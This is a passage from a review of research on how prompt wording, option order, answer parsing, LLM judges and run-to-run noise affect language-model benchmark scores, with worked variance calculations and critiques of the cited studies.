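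That comparison is less reliable than it looks. Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1 before measuring, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 between the language models' vectors means they didn't scale those, so some of the growth may just come from the vectors getting longer. The inequality also gives only an upper limit, and the probability may barely change if two distant vectors differ in a direction that doesn't affect the answer.

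To test whether the distance causes the sensitivity, they replaced one prompt's internal state with the other's partway through the model. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through, and to 0.73 at three quarters. The replacement at three quarters therefore cut the difference in probability from a factor of about 12 to a factor of 2. But any such replacement makes the rest of the calculation more alike for the two prompts, so the difference should shrink whatever caused it.

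The paper's results on order are limited. Heavily reordering the tokens in a template moved the vectors further than slightly reordering them did. It is unclear whether reordering moves the vectors further than replacing a word with a synonym, because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on this point.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look at how combinations of words affect the answer. They mask words in a question and record $v$, the log-odds that the model gives the correct answer. For the words "green" and "hand", which together can mean a beginner, the interaction is

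$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither})$$

If these values are 2.0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0, the interaction is 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0 = 1.3, which is how much the pair contributes beyond what its words contribute separately. Larger combinations follow the same pattern of adding and subtracting.

Qin and colleagues' sensitivity score is the average relative change in the important interactions when the template changes. It is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction switches between helping and hurting the correct answer. They tested 50 open models with templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators, and scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B. Most of the important interactions changed considerably even when the model's answer stayed the same.

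Scores were lower for larger models, for models trained to follow instructions, and for prompts with demonstrations. They were higher for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qin and colleagues found the same patterns when they paraphrased prompts and reordered instructions, but that was a secondary check, so the study provides little evidence about order in particular.

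They also found that interactions among many words were the least stable, and that model size, instruction training and demonstrations did little to stabilize them. Some of that instability may come from the formula, because an interaction among ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 values of $v$. If each value shifted slightly and independently when the template changed, the total would typically shift 32 times (the square root of 1,024) as much as a single value. Interactions among many words would then look unstable even if the model handled complex combinations no worse than simple ones.

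### Does a robust model have to ignore order internally?

Tao tested 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that models which answered correctly in any order tended to represent the orders differently, though they might be expected to represent them all in the same way. The problems were lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, mixed with irrelevant rules such as F(5) = 9, and the model had to work out G(F(3)). Tao put 100 problems of each type in the same 50 orders.

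For each prompt, Tao averaged the vectors of all its tokens into one vector, $h_{t,p}$, for problem $t$ in order $p$. If $\mu_p$ is the average of these over the $T$ problems in order $p$, and $\mu$ is the average over all $P$ orders, the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\frac{1}{P}\sum_p \|\mu_p - \mu\|^2}{\frac{1}{PT}\sum_p \sum_t \|h_{t,p} - \mu_p\|^2}$$

The numerator measures how far apart the orders are, and the denominator measures how much problems in the same order differ. Tao also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If two orders had averages of 4 and 6 on a single scale, and the problems within each order had a variance of 4, the numerator would be 1 and the ratio would be 0.25.

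Tao averaged this ratio over the layers of each model and compared it with the model's accuracy over all 50 orders. In all three types of problem, the models with higher ratios tended to be more accurate:

| Steps in the problem | Irrelevant chains of rules | Rank correlation | After adjusting for model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

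The last adjusted correlation, 0.47, isn't statistically significant (p = 0.078). The 16 models are also not really independent, since seven are versions of Qwen2.5. The ratio can rise either because a model separates the orders more or because it represents different problems more similarly. Tao's correlations don't show which of these correlates with accuracy, or whether either improves it.

Even so, the results suggest that distance between internal states is not a fault in itself. A left-to-right model almost has to produce different vectors for different orders, and Liu and Chu's inequality allows large differences that don't affect the answer. A model may even have to track each rule's position to find the right one. Tao proposes testing this by altering the part of the representation that reflects order. Set-Based Prompting already does something similar by removing order altogether.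 Llama 3's poor results with it could mean that the model was using information about order, or only that the input was unfamiliar.

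## How answer format and scoring create or enlarge the differences

A model can answer a question correctly under two templates and still get different scores, because the scoring program may recognise the answer in only one format. Some researchers argue that most reported prompt sensitivity arises this way. The evidence supports this for many of the large differences between templates, but much less for the effects of order.

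### A correct answer marked wrong

The correct answer to the question about mammals in the sample prompt was B. bat. Suppose the parser, the program that looks for the choice in the model's reply, turns the reply into capitals and takes the first A, B, C or D that stands alone:

| Reply | Letter the parser finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | right |
| (B) bat | B | right |
| Bat | none | wrong |
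| A bat | A | wrong |

All four replies are correct. A template that ends "Answer with the letter only" will mostly produce the first, while one that ends "Your choice:" may produce more of the others and so score lower, even if the model picks the right option equally often under both. The last reply can also create a false order effect. The parser reads the article in "A bat" as option A, so the same reply counts as right if the evaluator moves the bat to option A.

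Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how much such errors lower models' scores. They asked 36 open models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and their choice. They compared a parser's marks with those of a large language model that agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice tests, using the parser instead of the language model lowered Qwen3 32B's accuracy by 23.8 points and its rank by about 18 places. The parser nearly always found an answer in Qwen3 32B's replies, but the text it found didn't match the key exactly, as would happen with "B) bat" instead of "B". Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on these tests did not fall. On mathematics problems, Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell by 30.4 points, mostly because the parser found no answer.

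Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used only one answer format, so they didn't measure prompt sensitivity. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) gave four models the same questions under five templates, one of which asked for the answer in JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data. Phi-4 usually put its JSON inside the markers that set off code in formatted text, although the template forbade them. The parser could read only 2.8% of these replies, and Phi-4 scored 0.7% with this template. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst templates was 76.3 points for Phi-4 and 2.4 points for Qwen2.5-72B.

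Mehta attributes most of the variation to unreadable replies. Some may result from the experiment's limit of 24 tokens per reply, which applied even to the template that asked for reasoning before the answer. Phi-4's trouble with JSON is a real failure for a company that feeds the replies into another program, but it isn't evidence of how much science Phi-4 knows.

### Colons, spaces and capitals

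The best-known result on formatting comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). The paper tested models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification tasks, changing only details like separators, spaces, capital letters and the numbering of options. For Llama 2 13B, the best and worst formats were up to 76 points apart, a gap that a parser can't explain. In one comparison, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% on a task of sorting passages by type of stereotype.

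Sclar and colleagues mostly used likelihood scoring, so every item got a valid answer and none were lost to parsing errors. The possible answers were four types of stereotype, so guessing would have scored about 25%. An accuracy of 4.3% suggests that the model strongly favoured a wrong label, perhaps because of a bias like those Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3.

They also scored the models by checking whether the reply began with the expected answer, which makes it possible to see how much the scoring method contributed:

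| | Likelihood scoring | Matching the start of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap between best and worst of ten formats | 7.5 points | 12 to 28 points, depending on the model |
| Single changes that moved accuracy by 5 points or more | 11% | 24% |

Scoring by text matching roughly doubled the number of large effects, partly because some formats led models to give no valid answer. But the 11% under likelihood scoring didn't depend on whether a program could read the reply.

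The 76 points are an extreme, and the gap between the best and worst format grows with the number tested. When Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats with one demonstration in the prompt, Llama 2 70B had a median gap of 17.1 points and a largest gap of 87.6. GPT-3.5's median gap was 6.4 points, even though they had to score it by text matching. More recently, *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between demonstrations can shift accuracy by 30 points.

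### Shuffled answer options

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) reordered the options for GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five benchmarks. They used generation scoring and told the models to choose only from the listed letters, but they don't describe their parser. They report gaps of about 13 to 75 percentage points between the best and worst orders.

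These gaps are much larger than a change of order would cause in an ordinary score, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka chose the best and worst order separately for each question, knowing the correct answer. The top of the range is the share of questions the model got right in at least one order, and the bottom is the share it got right in every order. On a logic benchmark with three options per question, InstructGPT ranged from 24.6% to 98.7%.

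A model that guessed at random would do even worse on this measure. Three options have six orders, so it would be right at least once on 1 − (2/3)⁶ ≈ 91% of the questions and right every time on (1/3)⁶ ≈ 0.1%. The gap would be 91 points, though the model would still be expected to score 33% in any fixed order. The reported gaps are therefore the share of questions answered correctly in some orders and incorrectly in others, and most of those changes could cancel out in the overall score.

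Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that the order of the answer options matters when a model is uncertain between two or three of them, because it then favours certain positions. Options with similar meanings can cause this uncertainty. For example, one question asks what most items in retail stores are, even on sale, and the options include both "overpriced" and "expensive". Taking the majority answer over ten random orders raised InstructGPT's accuracy by 1 to 8 points, and GPT-4's by at most 2.

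Some of the effect of option order depends on the letters that label the options. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked 13 open models to write out the chosen option. A second program then picked the option closest in meaning to the reply. This cut the variance between option orders to about a third, which lowers the standard deviation by a factor of 1.7. The study changed the prompt and the scoring together, so it isn't clear which change helped.

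They also built a test out of random words, with correct answers chosen at random, so that guessing would score about 25%. When they put the correct answer in the same position in every demonstration and every test question, some models scored above 95% by following the pattern. When the options were marked with dashes and the models had to write out their answers, several fell to nearly 25%, but others stayed around 50%. An evaluator can therefore change a model's score by moving the correct answers in the demonstrations, even though the model is no better or worse at answering questions.

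### Marking with a language model

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, make the strongest case that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact. They tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. For five of the benchmarks, they compared conventional scoring (likelihood scoring for multiple-choice questions and text matching for the others) with an LLM judge that saw the question, the correct answer and the model's reply.

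On ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90% under likelihood scoring, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points. With the judge, it was 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 0.17 for the judge's scores, but twelve scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so this is probably a misprint for 0.017.)

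Rankings became more consistent too. For each pair of templates, Hua and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the models' scores, then averaged over all pairs:

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Each of the first four rows compares only four models. With so few, swapping two models that are next to each other in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so 0.50 on GPQA Diamond means the template still changed the ranking considerably. Hua and colleagues' higher figures for the judge on multiple-choice tests, such as 0.90 on GPQA Diamond, include three commercial models that they didn't score by likelihood.

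On MATH, conventional scoring did as well as the judge because the parser simplified each expression and checked whether it was equivalent to the correct answer. Good scoring therefore doesn't require an LLM judge if a program can recognise every form of a correct answer.

The comparison on multiple-choice tests put likelihood scoring at a disadvantage because five of the twelve templates required the model to begin its reply with words other than the answer, such as "I have chosen option". The most probable next word is then "I", and the probabilities of the options at that point poorly predict which one the model will choose. Sclar and colleagues' prompts contained demonstrations with the answer in the expected place, which suits likelihood scoring better. So Hua and colleagues' results don't show that the 76-point gap was an artefact. Hua and colleagues also kept the options in the same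 order in their multiple-choice templates, so they didn't test for order effects there.

Older models could be steady when the scoring was good. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the standard deviation of its score fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when a judge marked the answers.

### Twelve models under 26 setups

The most detailed test so far is *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026), which tested 12 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 3,679 four-option items from four benchmarks, under 26 evaluation setups. Of these, 24 combined four templates with six option orders and used a parser to read the model's choice. The other two scored each option by the likelihood of its text. The reference setup used the template with plain letters, the original option order and the parser.

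Gemma 4 31B came first in the reference setup with 88.0%, but its score ranged from 30.6% to 88.6% across the 26 setups. Four of the 12 models came first in at least one setup, including Mixtral 8x7B, which was eleventh in the reference ranking. On average, switching from the reference to another setup reversed the order of 29% of model pairs.

Parupudi then varied one choice at a time and counted the items that a model got right under every variant. The models averaged 75% correct in the reference setup. They got 60% of the items right in all six option orders, 40% under all four templates, and 31% under the parser and both likelihood setups. Parupudi concludes that the scoring method matters most.

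However, the two likelihood setups also leave the options out of the prompt. For the question "Which of these animals is a mammal?", the model would have to rate "bat" without the list of animals in the prompt. The 31% therefore combines the effects of changing the scoring method and omitting the options, which some questions need. Showing the options and comparing the probabilities of their letters would separate these effects.

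Parupudi acknowledges that some readers will consider likelihood scoring unsuitable for chat models. Without those two setups, only two winners remain, because Mixtral and Llama 3.3 70B each won only one likelihood setup, by three items and one item respectively. Gemma's 30.6% also seems to come from a likelihood setup, since it ranked ninth in one and tenth in the other. But its scores in the other 24 setups, worked out from Parupudi's list of winners and margins, still vary widely:

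| Option labels | Last line of the template | Gemma 4 31B, over six option orders |
|---|---|---|
| A. | Answer with the letter only: | 87.3% to 88.6% |
| (A) | The correct option is | 81.5% to 82.5% |
| A) | Your choice: | 74.2% to 75.2% |
| 1. | Answer (1-4): | at most 60.2%, and at most 52.5% in one order |

Even without likelihood scoring, Gemma's score varied by at least 36 points. Almost all of this variation came from the template, because within each of the three lettered templates the order of the options changed the score by only about one point. The template also largely determined which model won. Gemma won all 12 setups with the first two templates, and Qwen3 14B won all six with digits. With the third template, Gemma won four and Qwen won two, each by at most 27 items.

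The plain-letter and digit templates differ in their last lines as well as their labels, although Parupudi treats them as differing only in their labels. Only the plain-letter template tells the model to write nothing except the label, and Gemma did best with it. Replies were limited to eight tokens, so a model that began with a sentence could have been cut off before giving its answer. Parupudi marked an item wrong if the parser, which works like the one in the example about the bat, found no choice. Some of Gemma's 36-point variation may therefore come from replies the parser couldn't read. The published records include a count of these replies for each item, but Parupudi leaves the work of separating them from wrong answers for later.

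The short limit also kept the models from reasoning before answering, so these effects may be larger or smaller in models that reason first.

Parupudi reports that, on average, 95.7% of the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking came from items that were unstable for at least one of the two. An item is stable for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 setups or wrong in all 26, and unstable otherwise. On the items that were stable for both models, neighbours were practically tied.

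The test is too strict to show that the ranking is meaningless. A stable item can separate two models only if one gets it right in all 26 setups and the other gets it wrong in all 26, which will rarely happen with models of similar ability. Mixtral beat Llama 3.2 3B in every setup, by 8.2 points in the reference setup, but they still tie on this test. Parupudi claims only that stable items can't establish the models' order, not that the models are equally capable. The number of setups that reverse a pair's order is more informative. Gemma 4 12B was just ahead of Qwen3 14B in the reference setup, but Qwen did better in 21 of the 26.

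### What better scoring removes

Replacing a parser with an LLM judge can make scores steadier for the wrong reason, because a judge that makes many mistakes also hides real differences. Suppose the judge gives the wrong mark to a share $e$ of the correct answers and the same share of the incorrect ones. If the model's true accuracy is $a$, the judge will report

$$(1-e)\,a + e\,(1-a) = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

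so every difference between templates shrinks by the factor $1-2e$. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, a difference of 10 points looks like 8. If it marks at random, all templates get the same score.

Models that judge answers well make few errors on multiple-choice questions but more on other tasks. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, Qwen3 14B correctly judged 98.6% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but only 81.1% on SQuAD-v2, where models answer questions about a passage. The smallest Qwen3 model correctly judged 50.2% of the MMLU answers, no better than chance.

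Hua and colleagues' judge agreed closely with human markers on multiple-choice tests, so errors of this kind can't explain why the scores on those tests became so steady. A judge can also add variation. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores over the twelve templates was 0.5 points when GPT-4o mini marked the answers and 2.0 points when Gemini marked its own.

Human marking gives the best indication of how much sensitivity remains. Hua and colleagues had three students mark the answers to 300 questions, 50 from each benchmark, under all twelve templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond it was 48%, and on ARC-Challenge 14%. Hua and colleagues take these results as evidence that templates have little effect, and for the overall score that is mostly true. But someone who asks a single question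 gets one answer, not an average. (Some of the changes have other causes. The MATH templates also used different demonstrations, and nobody checked how often the answers changed when the prompt stayed the same.)

Changing the order of the options has a similar effect on individual answers. In Parupudi's reference template, all six orders use the same instruction, labels and parser, so unreadable replies should be about equally common in each. Even so, about a fifth of the answers that were right in the original order were wrong in at least one of the other five. Gemma 4 31B got 88.0% of the items right in the original order but only 80.3% right in all six, although its score hardly changed between orders.

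Better scoring therefore removes the differences that arise when a template changes how a model words its answer, or when likelihood scoring measures the answer's probability in the wrong place. These differences made up most of the score variation on Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. Better scoring doesn't remove the differences that arise when an edit changes the answer itself. These include many order effects, such as those in Chen and colleagues' puzzles, which required a valid proof and not just a letter.

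## Telling the effect of a prompt from chance

Suppose a model scores 80% with one template and 77% with another, on the same 500 items and with scoring that recognises every correct answer. The templates may have caused the difference. But the model might also have scored 77% on a second run with the first template, or done better with the second template on another 500 items. To tell these possibilities apart, an evaluator has to measure how much of the variation in the model's marks comes from the template, from rerunning the model, and from the choice of items.

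### Four sources of variation

Here is an invented model's chance of answering four items correctly under three prompts:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Item average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 90% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Item 2 | 70% | 55% | 85% | 70% |
| Item 3 | 60% | 45% | 30% | 45% |
| Item 4 | 20% | 5% | 50% | 25% |
| Prompt average | 60% | 45% | 60% | 55% |

The items differ in difficulty, with average scores ranging from 25% to 80%. A benchmark that happened to contain more items like item 1 would give a higher score.

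Prompt B is 15 points worse than prompt A on every item. This is a difference in prompt main effect, the amount by which a prompt raises or lowers the average score. Prompts A and C have the same average, but C is better on items 2 and 4 and worse on items 1 and 3. This is a prompt-item interaction. Its size in each cell is the actual score minus the score expected from the item's average and the prompt's average. Item 1 averages 80%, and prompt C is 5 points above the overall average of 55%, so without an interaction the model would get item 1 right 85% of the time under prompt C. It gets it right 75% of the time, so the interaction is −10 points.

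An evaluator never sees these percentages. One run of item 3 under prompt A produces a single answer, which has a 60% chance of being right, so the item's score varies from run to run by chance.

### The variance of a score

Suppose an evaluator runs $n$ items under each of $K$ prompts, $R$ times each, and averages all the marks. If the items and prompts are random draws from larger pools and the four sources are independent, the variance of the average is

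$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{nK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nKR}$$

Each denominator counts how many separate draws of that kind go into the average. The prompt term has no $n$ in it, because a prompt that is 2 points worse than average lowers the expected score by 2 points however many items the benchmark has. Only other prompts can average that out. (The approach comes from educational testing, where the prompts would be examiners. Messing uses a longer version with terms for temperatures, models and judges.)

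Take variances of 0.15 for items, 0.0004 for prompts, 0.04 for the interaction and 0.02 for runs. They add up to about 0.21, which is the variance of right-or-wrong marks at an accuracy of 70%. The prompt variance looks negligible, but its square root is 0.02, so a typical prompt is 2 points better or worse than average. The table gives the four terms in millionths:

| Design | Answers needed | Item | Prompt | Interaction | Run | Standard error |
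|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items, 1 prompt, 1 run | 500 | 300 | 400 | 80 | 40 | 2.9 points |
| 500 items, 1 prompt, 10 runs | 5,000 | 300 | 400 | 80 | 4 | 2.8 points |
| 5,000 items, 1 prompt, 1 run | 5,000 | 30 | 400 | 8 | 4 | 2.1 points |
| 500 items, 10 prompts, 1 run | 5,000 | 300 | 40 | 8 | 4 | 1.9 points |

The last three designs need the same number of answers. Running one prompt ten times barely lowers the standard error. Using ten times as many items lowers it more, but with one prompt it can't fall below 2.0 points, however many items are used. Running ten prompts on the original 500 items lowers it slightly more than running one prompt on 5,000 items, and the evaluator doesn't have to write 4,500 new questions.

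Miller's formula leaves out the prompt term and gives a standard error of 2.0 points for 500 items and 0.6 for 5,000. With 5,000 items, its 95% interval would extend 1.3 points to either side of the score, when it should extend 4.1. The interval gets more misleading as the benchmark grows, because it narrows around the score of one prompt.

Messing found this in a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. LLM judges marked 4,676 of these comparisons under five prompts. The 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt worked reasonably well for samples of 100 comparisons, but for samples of 2,000 they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

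The prompt term matters only if the score is meant to hold for other prompts. A company that will always use the same prompt can leave it out.

### Running the same prompt again

An evaluator has to run the same prompt at least twice to measure run-to-run noise. If the model gets an item right with probability $p$, the marks from two runs differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the item's run variance. Half the share of items whose marks change therefore estimates $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$.

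The same calculation with two different prompts estimates the run, interaction and prompt variances together. With the variances above, about 4% of the marks would change between two runs of one prompt, and about 12% between two prompts. Someone who only compared the two prompts would attribute all of the changes to the edit, although rerunning the first prompt would have changed a third as many marks.

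Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* explains why a single run can't separate the interaction from the noise. With one answer per cell, each estimated probability is either 0 or 1, so an item that a prompt makes harder looks the same as one that got an unlucky draw. The chapter discusses models and items, but the same problem applies to prompts and items. Many experiments on order have this problem, including Jiang and Zhai's comparison of GPT-5.4's answers to original and rewritten problems.

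Repeated runs are also easy to get wrong. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of LLM judges, 99.8% of the repeated requests at first returned exactly the same text because the service that passed them on had stored the earlier replies and was returning copies. This made the judges look more consistent than they were. Repeated runs are still needed at a temperature of 0. Messing cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which differences in computing infrastructure produced standard deviations of up to nine points at that setting.

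In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, using two prompts, five runs of each, and a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so results varied much more between problems than between runs. Even an unlimited number of runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Differences between runs would probably be larger at the higher temperatures that many coding evaluations use.

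Zhou and colleagues also show that treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent answers gives an interval of the wrong width. For predicting the score on new problems, the interval is about half as wide as it should be, because a fifth run of the same problem adds little information about other problems. For the score on these same 99 problems, it is about twice as wide as it should be, because it counts differences in difficulty between problems as chance. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate. With only 99 problems, the study would often have missed a difference of less than 5 points between its two prompts.

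The formula can also reveal that something other than ordinary noise is at work. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, ran four open models 50 times on each item of several benchmarks, at a temperature of 0.7, and reported the gap between the best and worst single run. Their standard errors make it possible to work out the run variance, and so the gap that independent noise should produce. (Fifty scores from a bell curve span about 4.5 standard deviations on average.) On the 1,319 items of GSM8K, the gaps were:

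| Model | Reported gap | Gap expected from run noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Ministral 8B | 3.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.6 points | 3.1 points |

Zhang and colleagues present all of these gaps as a sign that a single random sample is unstable. That explanation fits the gaps for Qwen and Ministral almost exactly. But independent draws are very unlikely to have produced the gaps for the Llama models, so something else, such as a technical fault or a change in settings, probably shifted the results on many items at once in some of the runs. If those runs had also used different prompts, a reader would have attributed the gaps to the prompts.

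Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models than for scoring one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from drawing items from the noise from drawing answers for many pairs of models. Two models that answer the same items tend to do badly on the same ones, so subtracting one model's scores from the other's cancels most of the variation in difficulty. The remaining noise comes mostly from differences between runs. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from runs was about twice that from items. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, it was about six times that from items for two versions of a model in training. Difficulty cancels in the same way when one model answers the same items under two prompts.

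### Checking a published spread

Li and colleagues' average spread of 1.97 points between orders of the same examples came from single runs on 500 test items. If reordering the examples only made individual items flip at random, without favouring right or wrong answers overall, the standard deviation of the score would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{500}}$$

where the bar means the average over items. The most that $p(1-p)$ can be is 0.25, for an item that is right half the time. Even if all 500 items were coin tosses, the standard deviation would be only 2.24 points. To reach 1.97, the average would have to be 0.194, so nearly four in five items would have to be coin tosses even if the rest never changed. That is hard to believe when about four in five of Zhou and colleagues' problems gave the same result in every run.

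With the variances from the worked example, random flips would account for 1.1 points. Subtracting the squares (1.97² − 1.1²) and taking the square root leaves a prompt main effect of about 1.6 points, so some orders seem to be better than others across many items.

This calculation is weaker for the classification tasks, because Li and colleagues balanced those test sets by repeating items with rare labels. Copies of an item are likely to flip together, so the score on 500 items with repeats can vary more than the score on 500 different items. GSM8K and MATH have no labels to balance, and their average spreads were smaller, at 1.39 and 1.68 points. Random flips could explain those spreads if about 39% of the GSM8K items and 56% of the MATH items were coin tosses. Those shares are still large, but less far-fetched for small models on hard problems.

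The average also hides individual results that are clear in either direction. GPT-5 nano's spread of 6.13 points on DBPedia is far above the maximum for coin tosses, and would remain so unless the 500 items were so correlated that they amounted to fewer than 70 independent ones. Gemma 3 27B's spread of 0.55 points on the same benchmark could arise without a main effect, if only 6% of the items flipped at random.

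### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues tried to measure how much of the variation in models' answers comes from the prompt. For Brittlebench, they used 15 edits of four kinds:

- changes to words, such as typos, missing function words and extra spaces
- padding, which puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt
- additions, such as a persona or an emotional appeal
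- paraphrases

None of the edits reorders sentences or examples, so the results are about prompt sensitivity in general. Some of the edits aren't small, since by default each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo.

The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The table shows how many percentage points the most damaging edit of each kind cost, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no demonstrations in the prompt:

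| Model | Changed words | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The commercial models lost about as much accuracy as the open ones when words changed, but less when padding was added. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Reasoning helped Claude only a little. In a separate analysis, typos, missing function words and extra spaces lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and by 2.4 points with it. The same three edits lowered its accuracy by an average of 5.1 points in the main results. The drops may be smaller in the separate analysis partly because it left out questions with unreadable replies.

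Unreadable replies probably explain some of the largest drops. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when quotation marks surrounded the prompt, and to 10.7% when the prompt also contained demonstrations. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would have scored around 25%. A model that scores 10.7% is more likely to be failing to give its answer in the required form than to be picking wrong options that often. On HumanEval, a benchmark of programming tasks, changing words in the prompt lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, because the model copied the damaged words into its code, which then failed to run.

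A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though most of these changes were modest. Without demonstrations, the average rank correlation with the original ranking ranged from 0.63 for line breaks to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. For comparison, swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of six lowers the correlation to 0.94. Models with nearly equal scores can also switch ranks because a few items changed between right and wrong by chance, and a longer benchmark would prevent some of these switches.

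Romanou and colleagues then split the variance of the marks into two parts. The prompt part measures how much the model's marks on each item vary across versions of the prompt, and the rest comes from differences between items. An item the model gets right under every version, or wrong under every version, adds nothing to the prompt part, while one it gets right under half of them adds the maximum, 0.25. The prompt part made up roughly half of the total variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It was over half on MMLU and GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

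However, this prompt part combines the formula's prompt main effect, interaction and run-to-run noise. Each model answered each version only once, so Romanou and colleagues describe their figure as an upper bound on what the edits caused. They assume that the noise was negligible because their decoding was nearly deterministic, but the study by Yuan and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. They also point out that harsher edits would produce a larger share. The figure of one half therefore applies to these models under these 15 edits, and ordinary rewordings could give a much smaller one.

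### Where the uncertainty comes from in two benchmarks

Messing estimated how much each source of variation contributes to the uncertainty of the final score. For MMLU, Messing used 200 items, four prompts, three models, three temperatures and eight runs. Items accounted for about 80% of the variance of the mean score. Another 10.5% came from differences in which items were hard for each model, and 6.7% from differences between the models' averages. All the terms involving the prompt together accounted for only 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts, which all asked for the answer in the same format.

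The results were very different for AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give unsafe answers. Three LLM judges marked 141 answers from models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' prompt had almost no effect on average, but it affected some judges differently from others, which contributed 12.4%. An evaluator who tried several prompts with one judge would have missed most of the uncertainty.

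More items can't remove a judge's bias, for the same reason they can't remove a prompt's. Anand worked this out for the reliability of a benchmark, meaning the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the systems tested. With one judge, reliability levels off however many items the benchmark has. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, it levelled off at 0.80 for a judge drawn from a pool of six current models, and at 0.60 when Anand added three more judges to the pool, one of them deliberately weak. Asking the judge to choose between two answers raised the limit to 0.99 but introduced an order effect. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. More items won't remove this effect either, but the evaluator can cancel it by showing each pair in both orders.

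Knowing which source of error is largest helps an evaluator decide where to spend a budget. On AILuminate, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs would cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the standard error by only a further 5%.

Messing simulated three ways of using the same number of model requests on MMLU: running each item three times with one prompt, running as many items as possible once with one prompt, or adding items first and then prompts. The first strategy's errors were 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the third's. With larger numbers of requests, the third strategy also had about half the error of the second.

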